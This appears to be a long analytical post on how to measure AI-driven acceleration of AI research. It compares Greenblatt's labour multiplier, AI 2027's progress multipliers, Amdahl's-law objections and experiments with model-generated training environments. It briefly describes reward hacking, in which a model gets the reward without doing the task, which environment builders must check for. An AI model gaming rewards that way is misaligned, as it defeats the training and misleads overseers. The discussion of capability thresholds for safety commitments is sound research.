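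Greenblatt suggested a stricter alternative: count only research engineering and ask how many times more productive the engineers would have to be to match the AI's help. He thinks this would be more straightforward in the short term, and that trials could in principle measure it, but that it would be less meaningful in the longer term. Both versions have the gap that the commenter noticed, since they could miss a model that is poor at employees' usual work but dangerously good at producing training environments.

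Kokotajlo and Lifland let both companies in their comparison use AIs in what they call a "static role". The company that otherwise works without AI may still have a model generate training data, run experiments on AIs, or use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. It may not use AIs to improve the training process, or to think of, choose or carry out experiments. Since both companies have the static uses, these add nothing to the multiplier. They aim to count only gains from activities like those that human researchers do now.

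The two rules give similar answers in most cases:

| What the AI does | Greenblatt's narrower definition | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the code for an experiment | Counts | Counts |
| Builds a training environment that an engineer would otherwise have built | Counts | Counts |
| Grades a few hundred answers that employees would have checked | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| Grades millions of answers during training | Mostly doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |
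| Attempts tasks during its own reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

"Static" is not easy to apply either. If a researcher asks a model for 10,000 arithmetic problems, the model's role is static. If the model detects that its successor is bad at dates, designs a new kind of problem and changes the grader, it is improving the training process. A company might have the same model do both in an afternoon, and might not record them separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that building richer and harder training environments should count as speeding up research, though the problems in those environments could also look like generated data.

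### New work and infinite multiples

Restricting the multiple to work that people used to do can change it greatly, even when nobody is training a model. In May, METR (2026) gave the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. She averages four documents and 0.8 code changes a day. If AI cuts a code change to one hour and she still splits her time equally, she finishes four of each.

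With AI, her old day's work would take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a speed-up of 1.67. Her new day's work would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, a speed-up of 3. A company that had set its threshold at 3x would be well short of it by the first calculation and exactly at it by the second.

The value of her work rises by an amount between the two. Because she needs both documents and code changes, METR assumes that the value is the square root of the product of their numbers, so it rises by a factor of 2.24. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always lies between the speed-up on old work and the speed-up on new work. One of these assumptions is that people know what AI speeds up and spend their time accordingly, which they often don't. Greenblatt's original definition is about usefulness, so it is closest to the gain in value. His narrower definition ignores some of the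 new work, so it tends to give a lower number.

The speed-up on new work can be extremely high when AI makes a low-value job quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". One of the two began making personal apps once Claude could build a working one on the first attempt. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had made almost no apps before, which suggests that he had never valued them much. Kwa gives similar examples from METR, including a colleague's tool for diagramming a project's dependencies. If a job would take 1,000 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, the speed-up is 1,000. But if the result is worth as much as two hours of the person's ordinary work, the AI has only doubled the value of that hour.

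In the extreme case, the AI does something people could never do, and the progress multiplier is infinite. Elsewhere in their argument, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not play as well as the best chess programs. They suggest reading an enormous multiplier, such as 1,000,000, as a loose average over fields where the AI is 1,000 times faster, fields where it is faster still, and fields where the multiplier is infinite. It can't be a literal average, because the average of any list that includes infinity is infinite, so someone has to decide how much the results people could never reach are worth compared with the others.

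Greenblatt's original definition handles some of these cases because it doesn't require the staff to reach the same result. If the staff would be just as useful to the company working at ten times their normal speed, because they would find some other improvement of equal worth, the AI is a 10x AI. The definition fails only if no increase in their speed would be worth as much as what the AI does. Comparing old and new work helps less here. Suppose an AI does nothing for existing tasks but can do one valuable thing that no human could do at any speed. The speed-up is exactly 1 on old work and infinite on new work, so a company learns nothing about how dangerous the AI is from knowing that the gain in value lies between the two.

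## Converting faster labour into faster AI progress

Two people who agree that a company has a 3x AI may still disagree about how quickly its models will improve, because they make different guesses about how severe the compute bottleneck is and how much of AI progress comes from software.

### Greenblatt's first estimate

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt put software's share of AI progress at two fifths and combined the two guesses like this:

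total progress = 2/5 × (1 + (labour multiple − 1) × (1 − compute loss)) + 3/5

With a 3x AI, losing a quarter of the added speed to the compute bottleneck gives a total of 1.6. Losing none of it would give 1.8, and losing half would give 1.4.

For a 10x AI, the formula gives 4.6 with no loss and 2.8 with a loss of half. Greenblatt's estimate of about 3.2 implies a loss of roughly 39 per cent. He expects the loss to grow with the multiple and compares it to tax brackets, in which each slice of income is taxed at a higher rate than the last. By his figures, 1.5 of the first 2 units of added speed carry over to software progress, but only 4 of the next 7 do.

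He also offers a simpler rule, as a "reasonable starting guess", that software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour multiple. Software progress would then go about 1.7 times as fast with a 3x AI and 3.2 times as fast with a 10x AI. Because three fifths of progress comes from extra computing power, which this calculation assumes does not speed up, total progress would go 1.3 and 1.9 times as fast.

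Both results are lower than the lowest figures he gave with the first formula, 1.4 and 2.8. That formula would produce them only if the compute loss were 63 per cent for the 3x AI and 76 per cent for the 10x AI. His true uncertainty must therefore be wider than the range he printed, and the decimal place in "1.6x" means very little. The formulas differ even more on what it takes to double total progress. Software progress would have to run 3.5 times as fast, which requires a labour multiple of between 4 and 5 by the first formula and about 12 by the square-root rule.

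### Amdahl's law and its limits

The compute bottleneck is one case of a general problem that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI can help with 90 of them. If the AI does that part 10 times as fast, the whole project takes 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. If the AI does it 100 times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours, which is 9.2 times as fast. No AI can make the project go more than 10 times as fast, because the other 10 hours remain.

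*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) raised this objection to the progress multipliers in AI 2027, which reach 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. With a multiplier that high, even a tiny task that AI can't speed up matters. If AI cut a year's work from 2,000 hours to one, but people still had to spend an hour on such a task, the work would take two hours and the multiplier would fall to about 1,000.

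*Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* withdrew part of the objection. Its writer had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean an AI that does what people with that job title do. In AI 2027, the term covers everything that researchers and engineers do to make better models, so by definition people can't hold up any of those steps. This definition supports a higher multiplier but makes the milestone harder to reach. The writer still found the highest multipliers hard to accept, and knew of no public list of all the work that goes into a new model, such as building data sets, tests and training environments. Without such a list, it's hard to tell whether an AI can do all of that work.

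Kokotajlo and Lifland also dispute that the law applies. The law assumes that the company does the same work, only faster, but an AI with better judgment would change what work the company does. Suppose researchers spend half their time running experiments. An AI can't speed that up, but it chooses experiments from which they learn five times as much. Progress is then five times as fast, although a calculation based on the researchers' hours would put the limit at double.

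This is a good reply for an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments, but a weak one for a 3x AI that mainly writes code. According to Kwa, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the acceleration from its model Mythos Preview was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". For a model like that, the hours that AI can't speed up are still a serious limit.

Staff can also move to the work where AI helps most. Suppose a company's researchers divide their time equally between two lines of research, and AI makes the first 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the second. If every better model needs a fixed amount of work on both lines, overall progress is only 1.9 times as fast. If progress on one line can replace progress on the other, everyone can switch to the first, and overall progress could in principle be 30 times as fast. Returns would probably diminish as more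 people worked on the same line, but the gain could still be more than tenfold.

### Task share, productivity and bottlenecks

Jones's model covers the cases in between. It treats the speed of research as a kind of average of the output on all its tasks, and a parameter called θ (theta) sets how much the weakest tasks lower that average. When θ is 1, the average is an ordinary one, and an AI that excels at one task can speed up the whole field. When θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and the slow tasks largely determine the overall speed.

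An earlier study by Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a typical value of about −1. The estimates are based on differences between human contributors, so they are only indirect evidence about people working with machines. But Jones gives a convincing example from his own field, economics. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

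Suppose θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending. If the machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already did, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone would give 1.5. The rest comes from moving the money once spent on those tasks to the remaining ones. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast.

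The results change greatly when the AI also takes over people's tasks. An infinitely good AI that took over a quarter of them would make progress 4 times as fast, and one that took over 90 per cent would make it 225 times as fast. Jones assumes here that AI can also do all the machines' tasks. Even an infinitely good AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make progress ten times as fast. The number of tasks an AI can do therefore matters more than how far it surpasses people at a few of them.

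Jones expects enormous gains where thinking is nearly all of the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest ones where experiments take up much of it, as in drug development. AI research has features of both, because its product is software but researchers have to test their ideas on scarce chips.

### How far extra labour can replace computing power

The surveys on this question are small. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined each employee of an AI company replaced by 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that the copies could learn much more from the same amount by designing experiments better, running them at a smaller scale and choosing projects more carefully.

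Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median estimates were that they would work at 0.6 times their usual speed with a tenth of their computing power, and at 1.18 times their usual speed with ten times as much. If computing power had the same proportional effect in both directions, the second estimate should have been about 1.7. The difference suggests that losing computing power affects research speed more than gaining it does, as one would expect if research needs both chips and people. This matters because a company whose staff work ten times as fast has only a tenth as much computing power for each hour's worth of their work. However, the poll was small, and respondents may have been thinking of their current projects instead of the ones they would switch to.

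Greenblatt returned to the question in Redwood Research's 2026 *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In his new formula, the speed-up in software progress is the labour multiple to the power of 0.55, times the growth in experimental compute to the power of 0.45. The exponents add up to 1, so a company that doubles both its staff's speed and its experimental compute doubles its rate of software progress. He now attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software, up from two fifths. With a labour multiple of 4 and no extra compute, software progress is about 2.15 times as fast and total AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

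He considers a labour exponent as high as 0.7 or as low as 0.3 "somewhat plausible". The table compares the results with those of his earlier rules, assuming no added computing power for experiments.

| Rule | Total progress with a 3x AI | Total progress with a 10x AI | Labour multiple needed to double total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 formula with his compute losses | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4 to 5 |
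| 2024 square-root rule | 1.3 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.55 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 2026 formula, exponent 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |

The old and new formulas both give 1.6 for a 3x AI, but this doesn't confirm the number, because the match comes from two changes that happen to cancel out. Greenblatt now thinks that the compute bottleneck slows progress more and that software matters more.

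Greenblatt's 2026 formula has no ceiling, so a high enough labour multiple can speed up software progress by any amount. A harmonic mean with the same weights limits the speedup to about 2.2 times. The two methods give similar results for a 3x AI, 1.8 times by Greenblatt's formula and 1.6 times by the harmonic mean. For a 30x AI, the results are 6.5 and 2.1. Greenblatt thinks his formula is closer to the truth, but he trusts it only for increases of less than about 30 times. Estimates for a 3x AI are therefore much more reliable than estimates for the systems that worry people most.

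Other forecasters use different conversions. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has a model in which total progress doubles at a labour multiple of about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so this suggests a required gain of about 40 times. By Greenblatt's formula, a true labour multiple of 40 would make total progress more than 5 times as fast. He suggests that Anthropic may have an unpublished model that differs greatly from the public ones, or that its survey number may not correspond to a labour multiple.

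The formula's input is how much faster employees work, so a company can also go wrong by entering an increase in their number. Ten people can't always do in a day what one person does in ten days, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In the same Redwood Research post, Greenblatt calls multiplying the number of staff much less useful than multiplying their speed by the same factor. If an AI does the work of 29 extra colleagues for every employee, the company should enter a number well below 30.

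### From lines of code to total progress

Kwa starts one step earlier, with the eightfold rise in code per contributor that Anthropic reported. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and that AI speeds up only the code. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. Eight times as much code then makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive.

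That model assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, so Kwa also tries others. Suppose code and other work depend heavily on each other. Researchers would then respond to AI by spending less time on code, perhaps 17 per cent, and they could produce eight times as much only if coding had become 23 times as fast. Their overall multiple would be 2.75. Now suppose code can easily replace other work. They would spend 83 per cent of their time on it, coding would have to be only 4.8 times as fast, and the multiple would be 2.91. The answer barely changes because the amount of code already reflects how people chose to spend their time. (It's partly luck. The effect is strongest when code output has grown about 7.4 times.)

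Kwa's calculation is also evidence against the strictest version of Amdahl's law. If extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase is hard to explain under that assumption unless much of the code is padding or isn't worth having, and some of it probably is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa's central estimate is a multiple of about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

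Kwa then applies Greenblatt's exponent to the 2.83 and finds that AI makes Anthropic's research and development 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning line, and Kwa calculates that a labour multiple of about 3.5 would reach it. Greenblatt's figure is 5.3. Both use the same exponent, but Greenblatt also allows for the third of AI progress that comes from larger training runs, and Kwa doesn't. Greenblatt's version better fits Anthropic's wording, which Kwa quotes as a doubling of "the overall pace of our AI progress". Allowing for larger training runs would lower Kwa's 1.77 to about 1.5.

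The labour multiple is just as uncertain as the conversion. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's labour multiple with Mythos Preview was about 1.55, which his formula converts to overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll was 4. If that were a labour multiple, the formula would give progress 1.75 times as fast.

None of these figures include growth in the company's own supply of chips, which Kwa finds alarming. He estimates that computing power triples each year, and by Greenblatt's exponent that alone multiplies research effort by 1.6. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while the labour multiple reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. AI would contribute only a factor of 2, so a company that tracked only AI's contribution would miss most of the acceleration.

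### How AI 2027 arrived at its multipliers

AI 2027 uses its multipliers to turn years of human research into months. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more chips, and then simulate the same progress with a multiplier that rises between the milestones.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next milestone, people alone | Time to the next milestone with AI |
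|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none if the coder can already do the rest of the research | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

The times are medians with enormous ranges. The 80 per cent interval for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million.

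The estimate of the superhuman coder's multiplier combines guesses about how much faster coding could reduce the wait for experiments. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team with all the chips would leave most of them idle while it wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the company could give every chip to its most important project for a while. The guess is that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments might contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, catching bugs and stopping failed runs early another 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments 1.1 to 1.5. The estimate also includes a factor of 0.8 to 1 because the AIs would all be copies with the same blind spots.

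A simulation combined these guesses into an estimate of 5.8, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. The low ends of the five ranges multiply to 1.9 and the high ends to 18. The simulated interval is narrower because five unrelated guesses are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. But these guesses are related, because overestimating how far good engineering can make up for scarce chips would make most of the factors too high at once.

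The same approach, with extra factors for better choice of experiments, produced the figure of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They trusted the two survey-based methods more.

One estimate begins with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast with the same chips, so each hour's worth of work gets a thirtieth of the computing power. In the poll of six, a tenth of the computing power meant 0.6 times the speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4 because they thought researchers at leading companies depended more on chips. Extending this to a thirtieth of the computing power gave them 22 per cent of the speed, for an overall speedup of roughly 7 times (30 times 22 per cent). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the company's best, then reduced the result to 26 for lack of diversity.

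The formula they give for the 22 per cent, 0.4^(log 30 / log 10), comes to about 0.26, so the starting figure should be nearly 8 and the result about 29. This error hardly matters compared with their 90 per cent interval, which runs from 8 to 139. Their decision to lower the poll's answer from 0.6 to 0.4 matters much more. With 0.6, the starting figure would have been about 14 and the final result about twice as high.

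The other method uses answers from five current or former employees of leading AI companies to the question about 30 copies at 30 times human speed. Their estimates for total AI progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with a typical value of 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get software progress, since they attribute about half of current progress to training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the AIs would all match the best researcher, which gave software progress at 24 times the current pace.

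The estimates of 26 and 24 both include the same factor of 2.5. An error in that factor would make both wrong by the same proportion, so their agreement is only limited reassurance. The factor comes from eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Real companies already have some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, which is 2.5.

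The five employees also estimated separate gains, such as the benefit of catching bugs before an experiment runs. The product of these estimates was about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. Estimating a speed-up in parts and multiplying the guesses gave a much higher number here, as it did when it produced 417. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 came from this method alone, which is some reason to think it is too high. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the problem, but they also point out that their list omits some ways the coder would help.

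The two highest multipliers depend on the same eight friends. They thought the best researchers' judgment about experiments, apart from their engineering skill, was worth a factor of 3.25 over the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which gives a factor of about 10 and a multiplier of 250. A rougher guess of another factor of 8 gives 2,000. One commenter quoted in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* finds gains on this scale reasonable, because the benefits of better judgment do not appear to level off among the best humans. But these multipliers extrapolate far beyond eight people's impressions of their colleagues. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that their forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and they have since published a new model.

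### A lower estimate for full automation

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson gets a much smaller number for a company that has automated all of its AI research. He assumes that computing power continues to grow at a steady rate, and leaves aside the possibility that progress keeps accelerating by itself. Automation lets the company's workforce grow with its computing power instead of only as fast as it can hire, because more chips can run more copies of the AI and train better models. How much this helps depends on labour's share of the inputs to software research.

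The calculator then adds the feedback from better AI doing better research. If each improvement leads to a further one half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, or 2, so the feedback doubles the speed. For a ratio of r instead of one half, the factor is 1/(1 − r). The formula works only when r is less than 1, since otherwise the sum is infinite. Using his quick best guesses, Davidson finds that software progress goes 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of AI progress, total progress goes 0.5 + 0.5 × 3.3, or about 2.1 times as fast.

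Davidson's 3.3 and AI 2027's 25 measure different things. AI 2027 compares an automated workforce with a human one at a single moment and deliberately leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Davidson estimates a speed that the company could sustain, which depends more on how fast its research workforce keeps growing than on how large it suddenly becomes. Jones likewise expects a surge in AI's abilities to speed up research more at first than later, wherever progress makes further progress harder. A company that had just automated its research might therefore improve its software 25 times as fast for a few months and still average closer to 3.3 times as fast over the following years.

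## A model the definition misses: poor at research tasks, excellent at making training environments

The commenter who had prompted Greenblatt to narrow his definition replied, under *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, that it might now be too narrow. An AI could rate below 2x because it isn't very good at what people usually do, yet be so good at mass-producing training environments "or something else" that it starts a rapid intelligence explosion. The commenter called this "not too likely in the short term" and accepted the narrower definition as probably reasonable for now.

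The same thing could happen with any other job that takes little of the staff's time today but would greatly improve models if somebody did far more of it.

### Why the rating stays low

A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom build training environments. Each makes 100 a year, so the company gets 5,000 environments for 5 per cent of its staff labour. A new AI does this job 100 times as fast but can't help with anything else. By Amdahl's law, the staff could now do last year's work in 0.95 + 0.05/100, or 0.9505, of the time, so they are about 1.05 times as fast. An AI that built environments instantly would get almost the same rating, because 1/0.95 is about 1.053.

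The AI could produce 500,000 environments a year with the same 50 people directing it. If the company had promised to tighten security at 3x, the promise would not take effect.

Even if the AI also made the other 95 per cent of the work 1.3 times as fast, its rating would be only 1.37x. To reach 2x, it would have to make that other work about 1.9 times as fast, and it would then no longer count as weak at ordinary research.

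The 5 per cent is an illustration, and the real share may be smaller because companies buy many of their environments. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 new companies that sell them, and believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen. Greenblatt compares an AI's effect with that of making a company's own employees work faster. Read literally, this comparison would give a rating of exactly 1 to an AI whose only effect was to replace those suppliers. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house, which would raise such an AI's rating even if the AI stayed the same.

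### Whether the extra volume counts

Greenblatt could answer that employees do typically build environments, so all 500,000 should count. Without the AI, making them would take 5,000 people, and the other 950 employees would still have their own work to do. The staff would have to work 5.95 times as fast to match this output, so on this reading the company has almost a 6x AI.

But no company would have hired 5,000 people to build environments. If the AI gets credit only for what employees would otherwise have done, it gets credit for 5,000 environments and is a 1.05x AI. Greenblatt's wording, work that employees "would otherwise do (or employees would typically do)", allows both readings, and the AI meets a 3x threshold under only one of them.

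Counting everything would close the gap but bring back the problem Greenblatt was trying to solve. Nobody would have hired people to grade millions of practice attempts either. Anyone proposing a rule that counts the extra environments would need a reason to exclude the extra grading.

Rating the model by value gives a third answer. METR's formula for the engineer who divided her day between documents and code gives a gain here of 100 to the power of 0.05, or about 1.26. The formula assumes that environments matter only in proportion to the 5 per cent of staff time they take, and the counterexample depends on that assumption being false. If a shortage of good environments is holding training back, a hundredfold increase could be worth more than everything else the staff do.

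Kokotajlo and Lifland count richer environments as faster research because they make the trained models smarter, even if they add nothing to scientific understanding. Their progress multiplier can easily include the extra volume, since it measures how fast software improves, not how many people the work would have needed. But their estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder does not explicitly include environment building, which they mention as an example of a gain missing from the list behind that estimate. The omission matters little for that system, which codes better than the company's best engineer and which nobody would rate below 2x even without it.

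### How people build environments

The first step is choosing what to teach. Mathematics and coding were the earliest subjects because the answers are easy to check. Barber and Denain found growing demand for office work, such as filing an expense report or making a pivot table. Doctors, lawyers and finance professionals help write tasks in their fields, usually as contractors. A finance task might be to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies. One researcher said the tasks should also share skills, so that learning one helps with the next.

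The next job is to build the setting, which for office work is often a working copy of a website or program. Kourabi and Patel report that suppliers hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash, that a copy often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a program as complex as Slack, the workplace messaging program. A single copy may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one. Spread over 200 tasks, the cheaper copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the more expensive one adds $1,500. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much, according to two founders.

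The next part is the grader, which may run tests, compare a figure with the right answer, or have another model score the work against a list of criteria. Test results are hard to dispute, but they leave out a lot. One researcher pointed out that many solutions to a coding task may pass its tests while only some make sensible engineering choices.

Setting the difficulty takes trial and error. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, the model has about a 73 per cent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and about a 92 per cent chance in 128. One person described a mixture of tasks that the model passes 0, 5 and 30 per cent of the time. As training goes on, the model starts to pass some of the tasks it used to fail every time, and the company might drop a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. A task that no model ever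 passes may be broken, so a careful supplier has a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

Finally, somebody has to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing the task. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations".

The main bottleneck, according to the interviews, is maintaining quality as the number of tasks grows. One founder said that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them. One researcher worried about how to make sure that contractors weren't just using language models to write the tasks. Another complained that people produce many useless environments by having an AI make a buggy copy of a website. Kourabi and Patel also found that AI companies still relied mainly on data produced by people, though they expected more from model-written grading criteria as models improved.

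If checking accounts for half the work on an environment, an AI that does only the writing can at most double output, however fast it is. To exceed that limit, the model would also have to be excellent at checking environments.

### Turning old code into new tasks

For coding, pipelines already automate much of the work. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, as an example of the process they expect the leading companies to use. It starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to programs, from 30,000 public repositories. The pipeline keeps those that solved a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model reads each repository and writes instructions for installing the program. The pipeline then runs the tests before and after the human programmer's fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after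 it, and the fix must not break anything that worked before. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests.

SWE-smith gets more tasks out of each repository by breaking working code. A model may add a subtle error or undo an old fix, or a simple program may swap two branches or delete a loop. If the change makes at least one test fail, the broken code becomes a new task. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many variations on these ideas. In Scale-SWE, for example, one AI agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third describes the problem.

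These methods are fast, but they start from programs that people wrote. A company that breaks more of these programs gets more practice at fixing bugs, but not at anything new.

### Experiments with environments written by models

*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with only the names of 100 popular internet domains. OpenAI's GPT-5 used these to generate 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. It then wrote a database with sample records, a set of tools for reading and changing them, and code to compare the database before and after an attempt at a task. When code crashed, the pipeline sent GPT-5 the error message and had it try again, up to five times.

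All this cost about $57 per 100 samples, which seems to mean that an environment and its ten tasks cost less than a dollar. The environments have no pages to click through, so they can't replace a $20,000 copy of a website, but they cost far less.

Because computing power was limited, Wang and colleagues used 526 of the environments to train small open models from the Qwen family. They tested the models on three benchmarks that the environments were not tailored to. The table gives scores out of 100 for the models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

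| Benchmark | 8 billion: before | 8 billion: after | 14 billion: before | 14 billion: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, calling software functions | 53.8 | 65.9 | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench, conversations with customers | 26.4 | 33.5 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe, using real online tools | 6.7 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Training on invented environments improved the models at other tasks, but mostly at easy ones. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 53.6 to 80.3 on the tasks that need the fewest steps, but only from 43.9 to 45.0 on those that need the most. Its score on the part of the test that checks for hallucination fell from 76.4 to 70.8. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their reward for correctly formatted answers always encouraged the model to use a tool and penalised it for refusing.

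Training on only ten environments made the smallest model much worse than it had been without any training, probably because it learned the peculiarities of those ten. With 100 environments it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

The quality of the grader mattered at least as much. When a language model graded the attempts by reading a record of what happened, the smallest model's score on BFCLv3 fell from 54.9 before training to 51.9 after. With the same environments and a grader that also saw the changes in the database, the score rose to 64.5. A company with 500,000 environments and a poor grader could therefore end up with a worse model than it started with. Bugs in the environments seem to have done less harm. Two AI judges found bugs in 74 and 83 per cent of a sample of environments, but rated only 14 and 11.5 per cent of the tasks as impossible because of them.

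GPT-5 was far more capable than the models it was teaching, so this experiment can't show whether a model can write useful tasks for a model as good as itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, provides more direct evidence. On a sample of 50 generated tasks, the model that had helped to make them succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. The best models from other companies succeeded at most 62 per cent of the time, so many of the tasks were hard but solvable. DeepSeek then used only tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning on an early version of V3.2. The model's scores improved on three benchmarks of tool use, including MCP-Universe and a version of the customer conversations.

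A model can evidently write tasks that it mostly can't do. This makes sense, since someone who sets a puzzle can start from the answer. This ability is the best evidence here for the commenter's idea, which requires a model to be much better at making tasks than at doing them.

In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked on adjusting the difficulty of training tasks. They began with 100 command-line tasks, in which a model controls a computer by typing instructions, and measured how often the model they wanted to train passed each one. A program then chose one of six ways to rewrite each task, making it harder, easier or just different by either deepening or broadening it. They set a target pass rate of 50 per cent and assumed that a deeper, harder version would lower the rate by 25 points. For instance, if the model passed a task 90 per cent of the time, the program would choose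 a deeper, harder version that the model might pass 65 per cent of the time.

A language model rewrote the instructions, files, solution and tests together so that they still matched. Wu and colleagues kept a task only if its solution passed its tests.

They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on the 100 new tasks. Its score rose from 40.0 to 49.2 per cent on one set of command-line tasks, from 23.0 to 29.4 on another, and from 73.4 to 77.1 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing in real repositories. Most of this gain came from having 100 tasks that worked. The best of the simpler recipes, which treated every task the same way, reached 46.8 on the first set and 27.3 on the second. Choosing the difficulty for each task added only about two more points, some of which may be luck.

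In both of these experiments, the tests were fairly similar to the training. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a wider effect, in which large-scale training on coding tasks drawn from real bug reports and requests also made the model better at other work with tools, at mathematics and at general reasoning. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, don't transfer as well to other abilities. Half a million environments could therefore be worth a great deal or very little, depending on what they teach.

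### Speeding up an old environment and inventing a new one

Some very large speed-ups from AI involve no new environments. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had coding agents rewrite existing simulators to run faster, for less than $10 each. Their version of Pokémon Showdown, a battle game, runs 16.2 million steps a second, 23,810 times as fast as the original, which ran 681. Basic training in the game now takes 15 minutes instead of more than four days, making it nearly 400 times as fast.

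Most projects would gain much less. Simulation usually takes between 50 and 90 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only 2 to 10 times as fast. A faster simulator also wouldn't teach the model anything the old one couldn't, although it would let a company run far more practice for the same money.

Rewriting a simulator is also much easier than inventing an environment, because the agent can check its work against the original. Karten and colleagues compared the old and new versions in several ways, the last of which was to train a player in the new version and confirm that it did just as well in the old one.

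A person or AI inventing an environment has no original to compare it with. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine environments that might turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. The model might have to predict the result of an experiment, or name the most promising research breakthroughs of the six months after its training data end. They expect that establishing the right answers will be really hard. They guess that human engineers would take one to four years to design, build and test the environments if the new training needed no more computing power than the old.

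The environments generated in the experiments fall far short of that, because neither group of researchers had to find a way to grade a skill that nobody knew how to grade. Wu and colleagues varied tasks that already worked. Wang and colleagues' pipeline generated new scenarios, but they were all applications backed by a database, where success means that the right records have changed.

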